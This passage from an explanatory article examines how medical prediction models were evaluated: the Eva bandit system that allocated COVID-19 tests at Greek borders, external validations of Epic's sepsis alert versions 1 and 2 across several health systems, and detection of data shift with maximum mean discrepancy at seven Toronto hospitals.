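Eva then divided the day's tests, about 5,300 on average, among the types. Statisticians call this kind of choice a multi-armed bandit problem, after the gambler who must decide whether to keep playing the slot machine that has paid best or try the others. Eva gave each type an index that rose with its estimated prevalence and with the uncertainty of the estimate. It assigned each test to the type with the highest index, at the point of entry with the most tests left.

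Laboratory results took up to two days, so without an adjustment the same type would have kept the highest index all day. After assigning each test, Eva therefore updated its estimates for that type as if the expected result had already come back. This left the estimated prevalence unchanged but reduced the uncertainty, which lowered the index until another type had the highest. The designers also tuned the system so that every type with enough arrivals received at least 500 tests a fortnight, roughly the number needed to tell a prevalence of 0.5% from one of 0.1%.

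Eva picked travellers at random within each type. Medical staff swabbed these travellers, who isolated themselves for 24 to 48 hours until the results arrived. Anyone who tested positive went into quarantine, and Eva used all the results in its next estimates.

Border agents chose only 0.6% of arrivals for testing at their own discretion. Officials kept control of the more serious decision of whether to require everyone from a country to show a negative test before travelling. Eva proposed countries for this "grey list", but the national COVID-19 taskforce and the prime minister's office decided. They wanted to be able to consider other factors, and the requirement had a major drawback, as it reduced arrivals from the listed countries by about 39%.

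### Infections found, and how the designers estimated them

The designers compared Eva with random testing and with three rules that tested travellers in proportion to published figures for their country of origin. The table shows how many infected travellers without symptoms each rule would have found, as a percentage of the number Eva found.

| Testing rule | August–September | October |
|---|---|---|
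| Random | 54% | 73% |
| By cases per head | 69% | 92% |
| By deaths per head | 73% | 89% |
| By share of tests positive | 80% | 87% |

In the peak season, Eva found 1.85 times as many infections as random testing would have, and 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as the rules based on country statistics. Scimex's *We could improve COVID-19 border control with machine learning* (2021) gives the same ratios for the version published in *Nature*. Eva's advantage shrank in October, when fewer people arrived and Greece could test a larger share of them, which made the choice of whom to test less important.

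Greece never used the other rules, so the researchers had to estimate their results from Eva's own data. Their method, inverse propensity weighting, gives

infections found by another rule = Σₖ posₖ × (qₖ / eₖ),

where posₖ is the number of infections Eva found in type k, eₖ is the share of that type's arrivals that Eva tested, and qₖ is the share that the other rule would have tested. Suppose Eva tests 80% of 1,000 arrivals from country A and finds eight infections, and tests 10% of 6,000 arrivals from country B and finds one. With the same 1,400 tests, random testing would reach 20% of both groups. It would find about 8 × 20/80 = 2 infections from A and 1 × 20/10 = 2 from B, a total of four against Eva's nine.

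The method works because Eva chose travellers at random within each type and tested at least some of nearly every type. If Eva had never tested travellers from a particular country, its data could not be used to estimate how many infections another rule would have found among them. The exploratory tests therefore improved the estimates and also made the evaluation possible.

The result against random testing is convincing, but the comparison has several weaknesses. Many people who completed a form never travelled, so the researchers had to estimate how many had arrived. They also excluded the most extreme weights, which could otherwise have dominated the total. In October, the gaps between Eva and the three statistical rules were at most about 1.2 times their standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. The actual numbers of infections are confidential, and the analysis covers only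 infections found at the border, so it doesn't show how many outbreaks this prevented. The designers were also evaluating their own system, and they disclose that one of them was an unpaid adviser to the Greek government and five belonged to its taskforce.

Some of the researchers' choices favoured the other rules. They tested those rules on statistics that had since been cleaned and corrected, whereas some of the original figures were absurd. Spain, for example, once reported a negative number of deaths to correct an earlier total. The researchers also assumed that Greece would have had the same grey list without Eva.

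The evaluation did not compare Eva with a simpler rule that used the same border tests, such as giving most tests to travellers from the countries with the most positive results in the past fortnight and allocating the rest at random. *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions* attributes Eva's whole advantage over the statistical rules to learning from recent tests. This is plausible, but a simpler rule could have used those tests too. Eva's advantage over the statistical rules is therefore good evidence for collecting test results at the border, but much weaker evidence for Eva's particular algorithm.

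Published statistics were a poor guide to infection among travellers. Bastani and colleagues used data on cases, deaths and testing to predict whether more than 0.5% of a country's travellers were infected. The AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.52, hardly better than chance, and rose to 0.62 when the model also fitted a separate adjustment for each country. Delay may be part of the reason, since many countries' case figures lagged about nine days behind infections among travellers. Travellers also differed from the people at home; German visitors to Greece, for instance, were younger than the German population. However, the test used Eva's own estimates as the "true" prevalence, and errors in them would have made any predictor look worse.

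### The price of finding out

QCOVID's developers had to work with the data that general practices had already recorded. Eva also learned from past results, but those results were at most about two weeks old, and its designers could choose which travellers to test next.

A system that tests only where it expects infections can correct its overestimates but not its underestimates. If it overestimates the risk from one country, it tests many travellers from there, finds few infections and lowers the estimate. Where it underestimates the risk, it tests nobody and so never collects the data that would reveal the mistake. The invented hospital's records had the same gap for critically ill young adults. Nobody else was measuring infection among travellers to Greece, so there were no outside figures to expose such errors, as CDC's had for Google Flu Trends.

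By one measure, exploration took up about 40% of Eva's tests, which went to travellers whom a rule based only on current prevalence estimates would not have selected. The average prevalence among the people Eva tested was about 20% lower than it would have been under that rule. Exploration therefore meant missing perhaps a fifth of the infections Eva could have found on any given day, but it kept the estimates reliable for the following week. The designers had to explain to officials why tests that seemed wasteful were necessary.

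The testing also burdened travellers. A family from a low-risk region might spend up to two days of its holiday in isolation mainly to improve an estimate. Because of the minimum of 500 tests a fortnight, travellers from countries that sent few visitors could be far more likely to be tested than others at the same risk. The minimum would mean testing 71% of a type with 50 arrivals a day, but under 2% of a type with 2,000. Random testing would have treated everyone alike but missed many more infections. To limit the intrusion, the designers left questions such as occupation off the form, although the answers might have improved the predictions.

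These burdens are modest because exploring meant only a swab and a short wait. Eva also measured infection directly instead of through a proxy, had results within two days and made thousands of similar decisions daily. Few hospital decisions meet these conditions, and QCOVID's developers could not have asked vulnerable people to stop shielding to learn who would die.

That may be why Eva has had few successors. Its designers published the code so that other countries could adapt it, according to Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. Rayo, Faulkner and colleagues (2023), in *Using Bandit Algorithms to Maximize SARS-CoV-2 Case-Finding*, studied whether similar methods could feasibly be used to find cases in the community. But a 2025 review, *Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management*, found that few of the systems it covered had solved large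 problems in practice, and named Eva as an exception. It found no government that had set a policy such as a lockdown using reinforcement learning alone.

Researchers can explore large-scale policy choices in a simulation, so nobody goes without a vaccine for the sake of an experiment. *Evaluating COVID-19 vaccine allocation policies using Bayesian m-top exploration*, published in April 2026, applies bandit methods to a simulated population to find the most promising ways of distributing vaccines. The ranking of the policies depends on what the simulation assumes about the virus and the vaccine, and researchers would have little evidence for those assumptions early in a new epidemic.

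## A sepsis alert used across hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which a patient's organs begin to fail. It contributes to about one in three deaths in American hospitals, and patients who receive antibiotics and fluids early are more likely to survive. Developers of sepsis alerts have data from plenty of past patients, unlike the teams that built the first COVID-19 models. But no single test shows whether a patient has sepsis or when it began, so developers have to infer both from what staff measured, ordered and wrote down.

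The Epic Sepsis Model, which comes with Epic's hospital record software, is probably the most widely used of these alerts. Version 1, which Epic released in 2018, is a logistic regression with a penalty that keeps the weights small. Epic fitted it to about 405,000 encounters (emergency visits or hospital stays) at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021). Every hospital that bought the model used the same fixed weights. The inputs include age, other illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures. The software gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes.

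### Version 1 at the University of Michigan

Epic's information sheet listed an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system between December 2018 and October 2019 and found an AUROC of 0.63. The AUROC measures only how well the model ranks patients by risk, and the share of sepsis cases it flagged was much lower than 63%. McNemar, in *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*, misread the AUROC as the share of at-risk patients the model identified.

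That share depends on the threshold. Epic suggested a value between 5 and 8, and a hospital committee at Michigan had chosen 6. The results below are for that threshold.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All hospitalisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases. It raised an alert in 18% of all hospitalisations, and only 12% of those alerts were for patients who had or developed sepsis.

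Many of the correct alerts were of little use, because clinicians were already treating the patient. Of the 843 patients with sepsis who were flagged, only 183 had not received antibiotics promptly. Staff would have had to respond to about 38 alerts to find one of these 183 patients. They would have had to evaluate 109 patients to find one who developed sepsis within four hours, according to the trade publication Healthcare Innovation.

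Hundreds of hospitals had installed the model before anyone outside Epic evaluated it, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they could not have noticed how inaccurate it was.

### Billing codes and antibiotic orders

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, did not think Epic had miscalculated. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he said that Epic and the Michigan team defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently, and that Epic's definition, which relied on billing codes alone, was imprecise. The Michigan team used clinical criteria, supplemented by diagnosis codes.

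A billing code is a proxy, like the cost of care, and leaves out sepsis that nobody recognised. It also applies to the whole stay, while an alert is useful only if it comes before treatment. A later result fits Singh's explanation. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of version 1 that also used diagnosis codes to identify sepsis and found an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. But that test took place elsewhere, so a different mix of patients may have contributed to the result.

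The second suspected cause was that the model's inputs included antibiotic orders. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2 pm and orders antibiotics. At 2.15 the software recalculates the score, and the order pushes it above the threshold. At 3 pm the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A standard evaluation counts this as 45 minutes' warning, although the doctor suspected sepsis before the score crossed the threshold. Researchers call this label leakage.

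*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of version 1's accuracy came from such predictions. The study used 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the criteria. (Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, and doctors often measure it when they suspect sepsis.) The team calculated the model's accuracy three times, leaving out more of the later scores each time.

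| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model ranked patients no better than chance when the evaluation used only scores from before clinicians had acted. Including every score would have made the model look good.

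Leakage explains only part of the final drop. Early in a stay, any model has less information to use. The median number of laboratory and medication orders on record was 22 at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when patients met the criteria. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nurses' assessments, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, by 0.09 (from 0.60 to 0.51), compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. Perhaps the remaining 0.06 of the drop in Epic's AUROC was due to its reliance on clinicians' orders.

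The method may also have understated the model's performance, because Kamran and colleagues represented each hospitalisation by its highest score. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria about five hours after arrival, while those without it stayed for a median of 86 hours and so had far more chances to receive a high score. This could help explain why the AUROC was slightly below 0.5. Even so, at the threshold the hospital used, the model flagged only one in five sepsis cases before clinicians had begun to act.

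### Version 1 in other hospitals

The model also performed poorly outside Michigan. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) tested version 1 in two county emergency departments in Texas. It had a sensitivity of 14.7%, a PPV of 7.6% and a median lead time of zero minutes.

Accuracy also varied within a single network. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals in which the model did worse at those with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses. A higher base rate made alerts more reliable in the invented city hospital, but in real hospitals with more sepsis, it also tends to be harder to tell which patients have it. Someone having chemotherapy, for instance, may have a fever and an abnormal blood count without sepsis.

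The number of alerts rose early in the COVID-19 pandemic. This is unsurprising, since severe COVID-19 causes fever, rapid breathing and abnormal blood tests, which are also signs of sepsis. Kamran and colleagues report that earlier research found a large difference in alerts between patients with and without COVID-19, but that the model ranked patients about equally well in both groups. A hospital that monitored only this ranking, as measured by the AUROC, would have missed the change, even though its nurses would have had many more alerts to answer.

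Researchers at Northwell Health, a health system in New York, pooled external validations of five Epic prediction tools in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026). TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports that the 22 studies covered 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. The sepsis model had a pooled AUROC of 0.65, below Epic's own confidence interval. The readmission and end-of-life models also fell below Epic's intervals. The model that predicts deterioration on the ward had the best result, 0.79.

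A hospital can infer little from the average of 0.65 about how well its own copy of the sepsis model will perform. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) report in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that published AUROCs for version 1 range from 0.47 to 0.83. The studies did not all measure the same thing, since the lowest figure is Kamran and colleagues' result for scores before treatment.

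Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models. It added that its current sepsis model can be adapted to each hospital, and that researchers had independently validated it at four health systems. Both points are correct. But more than 100 organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025, so the older studies remain relevant to their patients.

### Version 2 at four health systems

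Epic released version 2 in 2022 with three main changes. It replaced the logistic regression with gradient-boosted trees, a large set of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. It also defined sepsis by the Sepsis-3 clinical definition instead of billing codes. To meet this definition, a patient's records must show signs of a suspected infection (a culture of blood or another body fluid, together with antibiotics) and a worsening of at least two points on a scale of organ function. Finally, hospitals could retrain the model locally before switching it on.

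*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the validation that Epic mentioned. It covers 227,091 encounters at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory Healthcare in Georgia and MetroHealth in Cleveland. All four had retrained the model locally. For each site, the researchers found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, then compared the results.

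| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

For comparison, version 1 ran silently on the same patients. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its PPV from 7% to 14%. Version 2 was better at every site and every threshold. This is much stronger evidence of improvement than comparing 0.82 with the 0.63 from 2021, because the earlier Michigan study used a different definition of sepsis and covered only patients admitted to hospital.

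Version 2 depended less on clinicians recognising sepsis first. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, its AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. For the patients it correctly flagged, its median lead over clinicians ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan.

The alerts may have made version 2 look somewhat better than it was. Staff at all four sites saw its alerts, which may have led them to order cultures and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the Sepsis-3 definition, so an alert could make a patient more likely to be recorded as a case. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the switch, which suggests the effect was small. The sites had also been acting on version 1's alerts for years, and only the model behind them changed.

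The table omits patients who met the criteria for sepsis during the first hour of a visit. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from that hour if no blood count was available, because these scores were unreliable. The omitted patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. If they are included, the model gave usable warning of only about 42% of cases at Michigan, compared with 60% without them. These patients became septic too soon for any later score to help, so only the staff who saw them on arrival could have identified them.

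### A threshold copied from another hospital

Michigan's PPV follows directly from the other figures in its column:

PPV = (0.60 × 0.041) / (0.60 × 0.041 + 0.17 × 0.959) = 0.0246 / 0.1876 ≈ 13%.

Per 1,000 encounters, 41 patients have sepsis, and the model flags about 25 of them along with 163 patients who do not. At MetroHealth, only 18 in 1,000 have sepsis, and the model flags about 11 of them and 39 others. The lower rate of sepsis would by itself make each alert less likely to be correct. Alerts at MetroHealth are nevertheless more likely to be correct, because the model flags only 4% of patients without sepsis instead of 17%.

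Suppose that Michigan copies Emory's threshold of 37. Every patient who reaches 37 has already passed 14, so the change can only reduce the number of alerts. At 14, the model flagged about 807 of the 1,345 patients with sepsis in the Michigan data. At 37, it would flag only those of the 807 whose scores rose that far. If we assume for illustration that half did, sensitivity would be 30%, and the model would miss about 940 patients instead of 540. Staff might well welcome the change, because they would have fewer alerts to answer and a larger share would probably be correct.

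If Emory instead copied Michigan's threshold of 14, it would catch more than 60% of its sepsis cases, but its nurses would answer many more false alarms, so the mistake would be easier to notice. Thresholds do not transfer between hospitals because the score is not a probability and each hospital has fitted its own version of the model. According to Tuttle and colleagues, Epic recommends 25 as a starting point for evaluation and leaves the final choice to the health system. That threshold would have caught fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% at the other three sites.

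### Every score judged over four hours

Wong and colleagues counted each encounter once to calculate the PPVs of 13% to 26%. An alert was correct if the patient's score passed the threshold at any time before sepsis began, even three days before. They also judged every score separately, by whether the patient developed sepsis within the next four hours. Measured this way, with the same thresholds, the PPV was only 2% to 4%.

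If a patient's score passes the threshold 20 hours before sepsis begins and stays above it, a new score every 15 minutes produces 80 high scores. The first method counts these as one correct alert. The second counts the last 16 as correct and the other 64 as false alarms, even though the patient did develop sepsis. Patients who never develop sepsis add many more false alarms, especially during long stays.

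This is a more extreme case of the same base-rate effect. At Michigan, 4.1% of encounters involved sepsis, but Wong and colleagues' results imply that only about 0.2% of individual scores came within four hours of its onset. At that rate, false alarms will far outnumber correct ones even with a specificity of 96%. Staff at Michigan would have had to evaluate 69 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within four hours, compared with 24 at Emory. Over the whole stay, the number was between four and eight at all four sites.

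The relevant figure depends on how staff are meant to respond to an alert. A hospital that puts flagged patients on a watch list can reasonably use the figure for the whole stay, but one that expects a nurse to go to the bedside immediately should use the figure for the next few hours.

Few hospitals would show staff an alert every 15 minutes. A common solution is to silence further alerts for a patient for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence and found that it produced far fewer alerts, with no real improvement in the share that were correct. Tuttle and colleagues studied three hospitals near Boston and found that silencing made the ranking worse, lowering the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53. They think this is because patients who eventually develop sepsis often trigger an early alert, which then silences later alerts when warning is most needed.

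Staff may stop responding to alerts even when the hospital has not formally silenced them. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary, reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. It attributes this to workload and alert fatigue as much as to the model. Wong and colleagues suggest that a bedside nurse or a team meeting could separate true from false alarms. This would add human review to each alert but take time from other patients.

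### Three definitions of sepsis

Dutta and colleagues asked how far the accuracy of version 2 depends on what counts as sepsis. Their health system, Mass General Brigham, has nine hospitals in and around Boston. It trained the model on about 250,000 of its own encounters from early 2023, then ran it silently on 198,494 encounters between March and August 2024. Because clinicians never saw the scores, alerts could not have influenced their orders. The researchers then compared the same scores with three definitions of sepsis:

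- Sepsis-3, which most clinical researchers use and on which the hospitals had trained the model.
- SEP-1, which Medicare uses to judge the quality of hospitals' sepsis care. It relies on older signs of inflammation, together with organ dysfunction.
- The Adult Sepsis Event, which CDC designed for counting cases. It requires sustained antibiotic treatment as well as organ dysfunction.

The PPVs below are for thresholds that balance sensitivity against specificity.

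| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | PPV | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The same predictions give the model an AUROC of 0.94 or 0.85, depending on how sepsis is defined. The definition with the best AUROC has a lower PPV than Sepsis-3, because fewer than half as many patients meet it, so no single definition suits the model best. A hospital that mainly wants to do well on Medicare's measure needs the SEP-1 figures, but these are a weaker measure of how well the alert finds patients who will need prolonged antibiotics.

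The alert's performance also varied widely between kinds of patient, which the overall figures don't show. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Hardly any of these involved sepsis, and such patients are comparatively easy to tell apart from very sick ones. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was only 0.75. When the researchers judged scores over the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Some of the gap between MetroHealth's 0.92 and Michigan's 0.82 may have the same cause, since a typical visit at MetroHealth lasted about five hours and Michigan had more long, complicated stays.

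Dutta and colleagues also checked for the leakage that had damaged version 1. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 did not fall when they kept only predictions made before clinicians ordered antibiotics or blood cultures, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only those made before the first lactate order. This suggests that some of the model's performance comes from predictions made after a clinician has begun to suspect sepsis, although 0.75 is still far better than version 1's 0.47.

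In contrast, the area under the precision-recall curve, which roughly averages the PPV across all levels of sensitivity, rose from 0.24 to 0.38. This is possibly because the restriction left a sicker group of patients, who were harder to rank but more likely to have sepsis. Dutta and colleagues conclude that the model did not lose significant accuracy before clinicians recognised sepsis. That conclusion is slightly too favourable, given the result for lactate.

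At an alert threshold of 9, the model caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases but flagged 21% of all encounters. Raising the threshold helped only up to a point, because the positive predictive value (PPV) never exceeded 50%, even at scores that few patients reached. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a PPV of 60% would be a meaningful balance between alert fatigue and better decisions.

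### What local retraining fixed

Retraining addresses an obvious weakness of version 1, which applied weights from three health systems to hospitals that treated different patients and recorded their care differently. Epic's own figures for version 2 have also held up, with internal tests giving AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.86, close to what independent researchers found. But Epic changed the target and the algorithm when it introduced retraining, and Wong and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say how version 2 would have performed without retraining.

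Tuttle and colleagues offer a partial answer, because their hospitals ran version 2 as Epic supplied it. On 31,951 hospitalisations, it had an AUROC of 0.86 and, at a threshold of 25, a sensitivity of 62%, a specificity of 88% and a PPV of 14.5%. These results are within or close to the range for the retrained models. Much of the improvement over version 1 may therefore be due to the new target and algorithm, but a study would have to run both forms of version 2 on the same patients to settle this.

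The same study reports an AUROC of only 0.62 for scores judged one at a time, compared with 0.75 to 0.86 for the retrained models over four hours. Retraining does not explain the whole difference, because Tuttle and colleagues calculated accuracy separately for each hour after admission and then averaged the results. High scores and sepsis are both most common soon after arrival, and this pattern would have raised their model's AUROC only if all the scores had been pooled.

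Retraining also doesn't change a hospital's mix of patients. In Tuttle and colleagues' data, 7.0% of patients over 69 had sepsis, ten times the rate among those under 34. Yet alerts were correct less often for the older group (13.7% against 22.9%), because the model flagged about a third of older patients without sepsis and under 1% of the younger ones. Any hospital with many frail patients will have some version of this problem, whatever data it uses to train the model.

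A model can also do well in new hospitals. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (2025), Valan, Prakash and colleagues reported that Sepsis Watch, which Duke University's health system developed, had AUROCs between 0.906 and 0.960 at four sites in Ohio. Wong and colleagues list it among several models with generally better results than Epic's, but the comparison is loose because the studies covered different patients. At MetroHealth, also in Ohio, Epic's version 2 reached an AUROC of 0.92. The Ohio hospitals cannot tell from AUROCs alone how many false alarms their staff would have to answer.

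Small hospitals may find it hard to retrain a model on their own. The two smallest hospitals in Dutta and colleagues' study had only 102 Sepsis-3 cases between them in more than five months, and they relied on a model trained on data from the whole system. Larger systems have enough cases, but earlier alerts may have affected their records. All four systems in Wong and colleagues' study had used version 1 before adopting version 2. If their retraining records date from that period, some of the antibiotics and cultures that marked patients as sepsis cases may have been ordered in response to the old model's alerts.

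## Detecting a shift in seven Toronto hospitals

Researchers found the faults in Epic's first sepsis model by comparing its scores with patients' recorded outcomes, after many hospitals had begun to use it. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tested whether a hospital could get a warning of such problems before it knew its patients' outcomes. They used the records of 143,049 people admitted to general-medicine wards at seven Toronto hospitals between January 2010 and August 2020.

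Their model was a neural network that estimated a patient's risk of dying in hospital within the next two weeks. It made a new estimate each day, starting 24 hours after admission. Its 91 inputs came from laboratory tests, blood transfusions, imaging reports and administrative data. The researchers simulated its deployment by training it on records from 2010 to 2018 and running it on those from 2019 and 2020. Doctors never saw the predictions, so the model could not have distorted its own results by changing anyone's treatment. For the same reason, the study cannot show whether monitoring would have helped patients.

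### Why waiting for outcomes is slow

In an invented example, a ward admits 50 patients a week, 5% of them die within two weeks, and the model's sensitivity falls from 80% to 60%. Over four weeks, about ten of the 200 patients admitted die. The model flags six of the ten instead of eight, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The hospital also has to wait another two weeks for the last patients' outcomes, whereas it has predictions for all 200 almost immediately.

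In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) explain how to use a model's predictions to detect a shift in the data. They imagine a model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays, trained in August on data in which 0.1% of patients had the disease. For months it flags about 0.1% of patients. In January it flags 5%, and since the model hasn't changed, the X-rays it receives must have changed.

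If the disease still looks the same in each person who has it, the share of patients flagged even reveals the new base rate. For the invented hospital's score, with its sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 90%,

share flagged = 0.80 × base rate + 0.10 × (1 − base rate) = 0.10 + 0.70 × base rate.

At the district hospital the score flags 11.4% of patients, so the base rate is (0.114 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 2%. The hospital can calculate this without knowing which patients were ill. The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but they changed for the thrombosis model when researchers tested it in primary care.

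Detecting a change is easier than estimating the new base rate. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) altered sets of digit and object images in various ways and compared methods of detecting the change. Comparing a model's outputs on old and new images worked best overall, even when the assumption behind the formula above did not hold. Because this result might not carry over to hospital records, Subasri and colleagues repeated the comparison on their own data, adding noise or swapping inputs. They too chose to compare the model's outputs.

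A hospital could instead test each input for a change. With 91 inputs and the usual 5% significance level, it would get four or five false alarms on average each time, even if nothing had changed. The strictest correction would require a P value below 0.05/91, or about 0.0005, for any single input, and the hospital might then miss real changes.

### Measuring the difference between two groups

To compare the outputs, the Toronto team used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2008) describe in *A Kernel Method for the Two-Sample Problem*. If two groups of patients come from the same population, patients should resemble members of the other group about as much as they resemble members of their own. For reference patients x and new patients y,

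MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

Here k is the similarity of two patients' predictions. A common choice is k(a, b) = e^(−(a − b)²/σ), which is 1 for identical predictions and approaches 0 as the difference between them grows. The constant σ sets how quickly k falls.

In a small example, two reference patients have predicted risks of 5% and 10%, and two new patients have risks of 20% and 25%. With risks measured in percentage points and σ set to 100, patients five points apart have a similarity of 0.78, and patients 20 points apart have a similarity of 0.02. The average similarity is 0.89 within each group, counting each patient's similarity to themselves as 1, and 0.15 between the groups. MMD² is therefore 0.89 + 0.89 − 2 × 0.15 = 1.48. It would be 0 if the new patients also had risks of 5% and 10%.

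A permutation test then estimates how often chance alone would produce an MMD² this large. It pools the patients, splits them into two groups in other ways and recalculates MMD² each time. Four patients can be split into two pairs in only three ways.

| First pair | Second pair | MMD² |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, 10% (reference) | 20%, 25% (new) | 1.48 |
| 5%, 25% | 10%, 20% | 0.31 |
| 5%, 20% | 10%, 25% | 0.13 |

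The P value is the share of groupings whose MMD² is at least as large as that of the real grouping, here one in three. So even this large difference could not trigger an alarm with so few patients. With ten patients in each group, there are 92,378 possible groupings, and the computer tests a random sample of them.

Subasri and colleagues ran the test every day on patients from the previous 14 days. For retraining, they got the best results by testing 1,000 encounters at a time and raising an alarm when P was below 0.01. At that threshold, a daily test would give a false alarm on about four days a year, compared with 18 at the usual threshold of 0.05. The false alarms would tend to fall on consecutive days, because each 14-day window shares 13 days with the one before.

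### What the comparison cannot detect

A low P value is evidence that the patients have changed, but the change may be harmless. With enough patients, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Rabanser and colleagues suggest checking the model's answers on the cases most typical of the new data. A radiologist can do this for an X-ray within minutes, but a hospital can't check a prediction of death until the patient's outcome is known.

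A more serious weakness is that the test cannot detect a change in the relation between signs and outcome if the inputs look the same. A fixed model gives the same outputs for the same inputs, whatever happens to the patients afterwards. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model trained to predict death from COVID-19 before vaccines were available, which would dangerously overestimate patients' risk once most people had been vaccinated. Suppose such a model gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk, and vaccination reduces deaths from 20 to 10. If the patients' signs on admission are unchanged, MMD² will be about zero, although the model now predicts twice as many deaths as occur. The test also would not have detected a change if hospitals had started to send pneumonia patients with asthma home, since those patients would have looked the same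 on arrival.

Changes in the inputs can also cancel out. If a ward begins to admit patients who are older but less ill, the spread of predicted risks may stay the same. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this but think it very unlikely unless someone arranges the data to deceive the test. A hospital still has to check outcomes when they become available, even if the detector has raised no alarm.

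### Which differences did harm

Subasri and colleagues looked for changes that might harm a model in use. The shifts they identified were associated with lower accuracy across all patients, in some diagnostic groups, or both. They measured accuracy by the AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects the PPV.

| Difference between old and new patients | Shift detected? |
|---|---|
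| Model moved from academic to community hospitals | No |
| Model moved from community to academic hospitals | Yes |
| Admission from a nursing home or another acute-care centre | Yes |
| Age under 65 | Yes, and larger in younger groups |
| Sex | No |
| More sensitive troponin test | No |
| Fewer BNP tests (for heart failure) | Yes |
| Fewer D-dimer tests (for blood clots) | Yes |
| COVID-19 pandemic | Not overall, but in April 2020 |

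Surprisingly, the detector found no shift after two hospitals replaced their troponin test with a more sensitive one in 2015. At another hospital, a fall in the number of BNP and D-dimer tests did cause shifts. The model's AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system after the drop in BNP testing, and by 0.16 for those with digestive diseases after the drop in D-dimer testing. This may be because the model had learned from doctors' decisions to order these tests as well as from the results, much as other models learn from the hour at which staff take blood.

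These subgroup figures are less certain than they appear. Subasri and colleagues report standard deviations mostly between 0.02 and 0.06, but these come from training the model five times with different random starting values, so they do not measure how much the results would vary with different patients. The team also examined many diagnostic groups, so some of the largest drops may be due to chance.

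Models trained at the five academic hospitals worked well at the two community hospitals, but models trained at the community hospitals did not work well at the academic ones. When the team moved a model in that second direction, its AUROC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or older. For younger patients, the AUROC rose by 0.07 but the area under the precision-recall curve fell by 0.26. A hospital that looked only at the AUROC might have concluded that the model worked better for younger patients, even though its alerts for them had become much less reliable.

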